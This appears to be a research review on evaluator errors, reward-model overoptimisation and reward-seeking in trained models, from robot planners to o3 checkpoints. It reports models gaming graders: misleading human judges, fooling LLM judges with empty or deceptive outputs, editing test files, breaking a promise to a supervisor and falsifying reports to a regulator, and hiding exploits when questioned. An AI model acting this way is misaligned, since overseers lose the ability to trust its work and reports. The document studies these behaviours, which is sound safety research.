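Some errors in an evaluator are useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient training, in which well-scored outputs gradually become more likely. In their simplest setting, the logit of output $y$ (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the current average score. An output that the model rarely produces therefore gains ground slowly, however good it is.

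Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The mediocre output's logit at first grows about 89 times as fast as the best one's. Training then shifts probability to the mediocre output and stalls, because the best output is rare and only slightly better than the new average. An evaluator that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 prevents this stall. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be as long as you like if the best output starts out rare enough.

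The same mistake would hurt a filter. Among sixteen outputs from the untrained model, the best output appears less than 2% of the time and the mediocre one about 80%. A filter using the mistaken evaluator would therefore usually have no basis for picking the mediocre output over one worth −1. So an evaluator's quality depends on how engineers use it as well as on how often it is right.

Shang and colleagues also show that, over a fixed amount of training, errors about outputs that the starting model almost never produces have little effect. One rare, hugely overrated plan could still be a danger with longer training, because the guarantee then holds only for outputs that the starting model is exponentially less likely to produce. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that works out where the evaluator is wrong instead of finding its errors by chance.

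Their theorems cover a single prompt and a much simpler system than a language model, but they found similar effects in real training. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got half a point for meeting each of two constraints, it sometimes learned only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for meeting both, it could learn both. They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Even their improved measures of a reward model's accuracy correlated below 0.4, and sometimes negatively, with how much the language model improved.

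### The same arithmetic for a value-holder

The results about selection don't depend on whose estimate $U$ is. If value-child picks the best of 1,000 plans by his own estimate of how much he would learn, and his errors are as large as the differences in the plans' true values, he too overestimates the winner by 2.3, even though he cares about learning itself. The two kinds of agent can differ in which plans they search, how hard they search, and whether they correct for error.

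Suppose an agent has 1,000 familiar plans with an error spread of 1 and 1,000 exotic ones with an error spread of 3, and the true values have a spread of 1 in both groups. The plan with the highest raw score is almost always exotic, with a score of about 10.2 and a true value of about 1.0. If the agent corrects for error by dividing the familiar scores by 2 and the exotic scores by 10, it nearly always picks a familiar plan, with a true value of about 2.3. Foster's distinction implies that a value-holder has a reason to make this correction, or to avoid exotic plans altogether, while a grader-optimiser that aims only for a high $U$ does not, because the exotic plan already gives it a $U$ of 10.2.

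The value-holder can make the correction only if it knows that exotic plans have an error spread of 3. If it believes the spread is 1, it halves all the scores and picks the same plan as an agent that made no correction. This requirement is the weak point in Turner's claim that a reflective agent will avoid fooling itself.

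## Experiments that search against a learned evaluator

Experimenters can measure how far a learned evaluator misleads a search if they know the true value of every plan. In a simulator, they know this value exactly. For essays and answers to questions, they often need a substitute for the true value, and one such substitute was also exploitable.

### A robot planner and its scorer

Bakshi and Bose ran the cleanest test, on simulated robots. At each moment their planner starts from the plan of a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. It makes 256 noisy copies of this plan, each 20 steps long, and works out in the simulator what every copy would lead to. A scorer rates the results. The planner executes the first action of a weighted average of the 256 plans and then starts again. Plan $i$, with score $\hat J_i$, gets a weight proportional to

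$$e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how hard the planner searches. If one plan scores a point more than another, it gets about 1.4 times as much weight when $\lambda$ is 3 (gentle search), and practically all the weight when $\lambda$ is 0.01 (hard search).

The scorer is a small network that Bakshi and Bose fitted to choices between pairs of recordings, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Crowd workers made the choices for two walking robots. For a robot arm, the choices came either from a program that ranks recordings by true return with some noise ("synthetic" labels) or from the two experimenters, who compared recordings without knowing which was better. Because the planner uses the real simulator, it predicts the outcome of its next 20 steps correctly, and only the scoring step of Foster's two-step evaluator can go wrong.

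They recorded true return separately. They also ran the same planner with a perfect scorer, which used the true reward. The average true returns were:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner), 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper (one-legged), 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
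| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, searching hard instead of gently raised the return from 884 to 980 with the perfect scorer but lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned one. The planner and the simulator were the same in both cases, so the scorer caused the loss.

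Hopper is different because performance also fell with the perfect scorer, from 575 to 396, a bigger drop than with the learned scorer. A planner that searches only 20 steps ahead doesn't account for the robot falling over later. Without the perfect-scorer run, the drop with the learned scorer would have looked like another case of an exploited evaluator.

### The most accurate scorer did worst

With a scorer trained on human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. Yet this scorer was the most accurate of those trained, predicting 97% of the held-out human choices, while the lowest accuracy among the others was 75%.

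The trouble seems to come from the 55 of the 300 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well after they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 pairs the person couldn't decide and kept the rest in their true order, the drawer never opened. Held-out accuracy covers comparisons that a person finds clear, but a planner that already has a decent plan has to choose among plans that a person would call equally good, and the scorer had learned little about those. In recorded runs, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle.

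Accuracy checks can also underestimate a scorer. The Hopper scorer's step-by-step scores barely correlated with the true reward on the labelled recordings (0.08), but it ranked the planner's own proposals fairly well (0.66).

The search seems to go wrong in two ways. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's rating of the executed run rose as the true return fell. The arm had moved to a corner of the workspace that no recording covered and that the scorer overrated. On the plate task and with human labels, the rating of the executed run fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose read this as the optimiser's curse repeated at every step, in which the planner picks a plan that looks good, then replans before the promised benefit arrives, and so never gets it.

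The losses don't depend on the simulator or on the type of scorer. When the planner predicted outcomes with a learned model of the robot, the perfect scorer still beat the cloned policy, and return with the learned scorer still fell under harder search. A scorer that worked from camera images had about the same held-out accuracy as the original (87% against 88%), but hard search with it opened the drawer in 1 run out of 10.

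Simple filtering also failed when the scorer had less training data. The robot generated several noisy versions of the cloned policy's action and took the one with the best score. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, picking from 16 versions gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for a single noisy action without selection. Choosing among just 16 modest variations can therefore do harm, perhaps because the robot repeats the choice at every step. With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every number of candidates tested.

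### Where search was safe, and which fixes worked

More labels also made hard search safe for the full planner on the drawer task, where search with 2,000 synthetic labels raised the return from 899 to 948. They did not help on the plate task, where search lowered the return from 977 to 319. On a third arm task, opening a window, search helped at every number of labels tested. Noise did little damage to the cloned plan on that task, and the scorer could pick out plans that made up for it. So neither the number of labels nor their accuracy is enough to predict whether search will raise the return.

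Bakshi and Bose then tried several fixes. The first row below gives the result when the planner ignores the scores and averages all its noisy plans.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
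| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble rates a plan by the average of five scorers minus a penalty for their disagreement. With synthetic labels, it rescued the drawer, probably because the scorers disagreed about the unexplored corner. It barely helped with human labels, where all five scorers had learned from the same person's choices and made the same mistakes.

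The calibrated method first checks how often the scorer agrees with a trusted ranking on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. It uses this to estimate the spread of the error and limits the search according to the bound described earlier. It was the safest fix, and the arm completed its task in every run. But the table shows that, on the drawer with human labels, it achieved this by not searching at all, because its check had rated the scorer useless. On the plate it did worse than no search.

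The trusted ranking came from the true return, which a real robot wouldn't have. When the person who had labelled the drawer clips ranked the 100 pairs instead, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other experimenter's rankings, it searched very little and succeeded every time. Both people had marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, so the scorer's agreement with them on the remaining, clearer pairs overstated its accuracy. After a correction for ties, the first person's rankings also led to success in all 10 runs.

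The most useful step was to label the planner's own runs. When half of the 500 synthetic labels came from those runs, hard search scored 834 on the drawer task instead of 504. Combined with the cautious ensemble, it scored 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

A robot that held the values itself could have failed in the same way with the same scorer, though it would have had its own reason to check the scorer before trusting it. In these experiments, that caution came from the designers. The tests were also small and used simulated robots, with human labels from two people and most averages taken over 10 runs.

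### Gold and proxy reward models

Researchers had seen the same rise and fall in language models four years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before quality drops. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* models on 90,000 of the labels, optimised answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

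They used the proxy as a filter, keeping the best-scoring of $n$ answers (*best-of-$n$*), and as a training signal for reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the starting model by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

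Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Their values differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Beyond twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$, the answers are worse than they would be without any optimisation.

For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows very slowly with $n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, quality would peak at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers, and would return to its starting level at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results when they tested it with up to 60,000.

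Independent, normally distributed errors can't make the gold score fall, so the proxies must have made errors of a worse kind to produce the falling part of the curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it in answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

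Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same distance and exploited the proxy by about the same amount. This seems to contradict the expectation that smarter agents do more damage, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They also thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and the curves might not apply to a model that could.

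### What later work added to the curves

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods also suffer from overoptimisation, even though they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

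Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with spread $\sigma$, the labels consist of $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. Then no method that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can improve average quality by more than

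$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and in this model they give no information about any others. The best of $m$ normal draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so even a perfect choice among the compared answers can't do better than that. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, moving further from the starting model guarantees no further improvement and risks exploiting the proxy.

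Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak gold score reached with each proxy grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0% of the variation explained, against 99.2%), but growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ clearly did not fit. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a language model, and no humans took part. They could also locate each peak using the gold score, whereas someone with only a proxy would see its score keep rising, with no sign that the peak had passed.

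### Human judges

A gold model has no lapses of attention, and a clever argument can't sway its judgement unless its training left that weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, with a bonus for being right. The evaluators could run the programs and write their own tests.

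The training signal stood in for these evaluators. For the stories, it came from a reward model trained either on human judgements of this task or on general chat preferences. For the programs, it rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

After training, people approved of the models' output more often, by 6 and 9 percentage points on the two story setups and 14 points on programs. Correctness hardly changed. The telling figure is how often people accepted an output that was wrong:

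| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent as much time on the new outputs as on the old ones, or slightly more, so they weren't getting lazy. The models trained to answer questions about stories argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. After training, the wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, they became more accurate and misled people far less.

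The story half of this experiment has a serious weakness as evidence that training on approval teaches persuasion. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which didn't contain the answer in 86–88% of cases. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

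Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full story, a newer language model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, while some of the exploitation must have depended on the older model or the original prompts. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study.

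Wen and colleagues said the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is fair for some evaluators, and it matches the theorems about judges who see only part of what happened, but it narrows the conclusion. The story results show what happens when neither the model nor its evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones. They don't show that approval training makes models misleading when honest work is possible and the evaluator can recognise it. The objection applies less to the programming result, since a program that passes two tests has done at least some of the job. Still, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to check.

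### Language models as judges

Companies increasingly use language models to judge responses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such a judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer and only has to say whether a response matches. They discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing a few words with no solution in them, which the judge kept marking as correct.

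They then tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the share that each judge accepted was, on average:

| Judge | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% |

The large Qwen model did much worse than the small one, so size alone doesn't protect a judge. Asking a judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had more success with extra training. They added 20,000 examples of responses that break off after the first sentence, all marked wrong, and the retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, even though none of the ten had been in the training data. The retrained judges still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. However, this fixes only one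 flaw that the researchers could already describe, and they found it only because the collapse was so obvious.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious failure in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed the gold-and-proxy design, with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then trained language models against these judges.

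Judges that didn't reason produced the familiar pattern, in which most of the trained models reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when the experimenters read the outputs of one of these models, the small Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge. It used the same trick in all of the 100 or so examples they checked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

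The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, the small model beat the baseline system about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A high score from an independent judge is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because judges built from similar language models can share the same weakness.

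As with the robots, accuracy on ordinary examples did not predict the results of training. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did, yet training against the larger judge lowered the gold score, while training against the smaller one raised it.

Another way to steady a judge is to give it a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that few people had tested how reliable such checklists remain under optimisation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) includes one such test, by Mahmoud and colleagues. A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's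 weight was on things an answer should mention. The trained model's answers mentioned more of these things but were longer, less accurate and worse overall.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple countermeasure, which is to ignore a random part of the checklist at each training step. With this method, a separate judge's scores rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. That judge is also a language model, so it is not entirely clear what improved.

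### Exploitation without an aim

Bakshi and Bose built their planner to search for high scores, so it is a grader-optimiser. In best-of-$n$, the language model that writes the answers does not aim for high scores. Both setups exploited their evaluators, so exploitation alone does not prove that the model producing the outputs was trying to exploit the evaluator.

The trained models' behaviour is harder to interpret. The model whose programs passed the evaluators' own tests may have learned to anticipate its testers. But people's simple tests resemble each other, so a model that has learned to pass two of them will often pass the next few without anticipating anyone. The small model that fooled GPT-4.1 improved suddenly after hundreds of steps. It could have found a successful strategy by chance, which training then reinforced, or it could have learned what judges respond to. To separate the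 two explanations, an experimenter has to change what the grader rewards, tell the model, and see whether its behaviour changes before any further training.

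## Experiments that test whether trained models follow the grader

It is hard to tell whether a trained model pursues the grader's approval or the intended aim, because both lead to the same behaviour wherever the grader rewards what was intended, and engineers try to build graders that do this nearly everywhere. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. An experimenter can distinguish this from pursuing the coin only by placing the coin somewhere else.

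For a language model, moving the coin means making the grader reward one thing when the people the model serves want another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), mostly at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous tendencies, found a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use. A model may be more reward-seeking when it writes code than when it chats. By this definition, a model that has only picked up habits that happened to score well isn't reward-seeking at all.

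Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it follows the grader. Some *checkpoints*, saved copies of a model from partway through training, write about graders. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 decided to satisfy the grader and ignored the user. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and long reasoning often contains so many considerations that nobody can tell which one produced the action.

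### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They describe an imaginary world in a few paragraphs, and a language model breaks the description into separate facts and writes about 4,600 documents that take those facts for granted, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers. They then train the model they are studying on these documents, as they would on ordinary text. In one invented transcript of a staff meeting, a speaker reports that the head of OpenAI sees double quotation marks in code as a reflection of the company's core values. A model that read this in a prompt would probably disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents cover only what various parties prefer, never how AI models behave, because a model could imitate behaviour it had read about.

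Most of the invented preferences concern three style choices in Python: whether to build a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop at the first one. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model that switches style is probably responding to someone's preference.

Implanting a single preference was not enough to show whether a model follows the grader. If a model starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please the users. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional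 EU law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would support the law and wrote comprehensions to please the leadership. Models shifted their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and that another authority $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that contain $f$, the gap between the copies is

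$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose a model normally uses comprehensions 60% of the time. If it ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight, the two copies still behave alike and the gap is zero. If it follows the grader, the rates might be 90% and 20%, a gap of 70 points. If it follows the other authority, the rates swap and the gap is −70 points.

Percentage points are a poor unit when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. Most of the results therefore use log-odds. If $p$ is the share of answers with the feature in the first copy and $q$ the share in the second, the gap becomes

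$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and counts as 0.36 on this scale, while a rise from 1% to 10% multiplies them by 11 and counts as 2.4. The researchers in effect add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it to every count, to keep the numbers finite.

The experiments test whether models follow the grader over three alternatives: the worldwide community of people who use AI to write code, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law. The law is a control, since a coding model has little reason to follow it.

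### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the researchers first built three *model organisms*, which are models with a deliberately planted trait. They put gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, in workspaces where three authorities (the users, the grader and the leadership) wanted incompatible things. They told it to side with one authority and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction from those runs and had the model's reasoning rewritten so that pleasing that authority looked like its own wish. Training on the edited runs produced one model devoted to each authority.

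On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. With the grader-pleasing model, for example, the gap against users on comprehensions was 81 points. The user-pleasing model did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on three other kinds of coding task. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing trait took hold least firmly. Compared with the original, the user-pleasing model had moved towards users on all four kinds of task. So the method seems better at showing how two versions of a model differ than whom a single model tries to please. The planted traits also came from a fairly small set of examples and may be shallow, which makes them an imperfect stand-in for an aim that forms over a long training run.

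The checks also showed that the meaning of a gap is ambiguous. The leadership-pleasing model correctly identified the style the EU law preferred only 27% of the time. Training on the same EU documents without the competing ones raised this to 100%. Each of the three models recalled its own authority's preference best. A gap can therefore arise because a model weighs both preferences and follows one, or because it recalls only one.

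### Checkpoints from o3's training

The main results come from four checkpoints of o3, taken from a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at capability. The figures show how this kind of training affected one model before it received any safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used.

The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every style choice and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose relative to each of the other authorities (users, leadership and the EU) between the first checkpoint and the last. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority it read about. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks but uneven elsewhere. On a test that combines coding with ethical dilemmas, the estimated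 probability of a rise relative to users was only 17%.

Quotation marks matter to hardly anyone, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, a model can finish its programming task only by using a certain file-editing tool. To get permission to use any tools of that sort, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use this one. It can keep the promise and admit that it couldn't do the task, or it can break the promise and finish. Beforehand, one copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another copy learned the opposite. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise:

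| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted in both conditions. When it kept its promise, it went against what it had learned about the leadership, so loyalty to its developer can't explain its honesty. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap was again small early and large late.

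The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested such a model where it expected honesty to be graded would see a good result that might not hold elsewhere.

In one run the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure whether or not the task gets done. It reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word and that the grader would mark this as a fail, then made the promise and used the tool anyway.

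### What else could explain the rise

In that run, the model overrode a preference it remembered, but this may be unusual. In the coding-style tests that the researchers checked for this, the checkpoints' reasoning hardly ever mentioned what users, the leadership or the EU preferred, but mentioned the grader's preference far more often. Much of the gap in style may therefore arise because the model thinks of the grader and forgets that anyone disagrees. This is still reward-seeking, since the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, but it is less alarming than deliberate disobedience.

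Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in general. On ten of the tests, among the answers with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the early checkpoint's answers mentioned them, compared with about 11% of the late one's. To see whether better recall explained the whole rise, Højmark and colleagues looked only at answers whose reasoning recalled some authority's preference correctly and got none wrong. The grader's lead still grew. But on each of those ten tests, no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition, so the comparison is based on few answers. Direct questions gave no sign of a difference in knowledge, since every checkpoint could state what the grader preferred.

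Another possibility is that the idea of a grader is closer to code than the idea of a company's leadership is, and a model that programs better makes the connection more readily. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as close to code, but they haven't yet done so.

Each rate also comes from a single fine-tuned copy. The researchers' probabilities account for chance in a copy's answers, but not in how its training turned out. They repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and got rates between 82% and 88%, a small spread compared with most of the gaps they report. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the rates might have varied more with independent sets.

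A prompt-only version of the experiment gives mixed evidence on whether reward-seeking rose during training. The researchers state the two opposing preferences in the prompt and do no further training. When they explicitly order a model to please one authority, this method correctly identifies which one. With ordinary instructions, both the early and the late o3 checkpoint favoured the grader, but the late one didn't consistently favour it more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while the gap between the grader and the leadership went from 50 to 48. When the researchers put the preferences in two other places, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

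Højmark and colleagues trust the documents more than the prompts, mainly because the late checkpoint does more metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight beyond the task as given), which makes its response to a stated preference hard to interpret. It had also become worse at following instructions of any kind. Results from the newer GPT-5.5 are another reason to distrust prompts. Adding one short line that tends to trigger reasoning about tests changed its gaps from 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to 9 and 5 points against the grader.

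These are good reasons, but the researchers also count it in the documents' favour that they give the expected result, with the late checkpoint more reward-seeking than the early one. The researchers adjusted the documents and the training recipe many times before the results became reliable. The rise in reward-seeking is therefore weaker evidence than if they had fixed the method beforehand, and it comes from one training run of one model. This problem affects the contrast between 87% and 9% less, because that contrast is between two copies of the same checkpoint.

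The method also depends on models believing invented documents. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for doubts and confirmed only one case in which a model wondered whether what it had learned was a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model wrote down, and more capable models may notice implanted beliefs and hide their reaction. Most of the tests were short programming tasks rather than the long projects in which a model that follows its grader could do the most damage.

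### Models that learned to cheat

Changing a model's beliefs about something unrelated to its exploits can help to show whether it has picked up one useful trick or tries to satisfy evaluators more generally. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had trained two models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues gave them the same documents about Python style as before. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was:

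| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A habit of editing test files would not by itself make a model respond to a grader's preference for comprehensions. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the increase suggests that the training had produced a broader tendency to give graders what they want. The table fits Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5. Kimi's figures may also be small because it comes from a Chinese company and is unlikely to treat OpenAI's graders as its own.

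The original gpt-oss-120b, with its 33 points, is a released model that nobody had trained to cheat, so a lean towards the grader isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints or models deliberately trained to cheat.

The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b behaved oddly even when there was nothing to exploit. In one check, when the researchers asked it in plain conversation which style users preferred, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts, usually because it tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in another source it had no access to.

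A model can have a broad tendency to follow graders without being generally malicious. According to a comment on *RL creates split personas*, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of real exploits. The resulting model was very reward-seeking but didn't show the general misbehaviour that some earlier models developed after similar training. Whether reward-seeking spreads to general misbehaviour may depend on how engineers frame the exploits, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

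Samuel Marks and colleagues had already built a model with this kind of aim in 2025. They used invented documents to teach it which responses reward models score highly, and trained it to seek high scores. The model also followed reward-model preferences that it had never been rewarded for following. Separate habits could not explain this, because no habit would have formed around an unrewarded preference. The model had to combine what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to seek high scores from them. Marks and colleagues set out to produce this combination, so their result shows that it is possible but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

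Questioning such a model may reveal nothing. *Split Personality Training* (2026) studies a model that Anthropic trained to exploit fictional biases and never admit it. When asked to review its own answers, the model detected none of the exploits. The researchers then trained a second, honest persona that could draw on the model's internal states without affecting its behaviour. This persona detected the exploits with 96% accuracy.

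### Steering a model towards "automated grading"

These experiments all specify what the grader prefers. The experiment in *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* changes only how closely a model's internal state resembles its state when it expects a machine to check its work. The experimenters wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model that a script would verify its answer, and in the other that a human would evaluate it. They recorded the activity of the model's internal units and averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This gave them a direction from "human" to "automated", and they added a positive or negative multiple of it to one layer while the model worked on other tasks.

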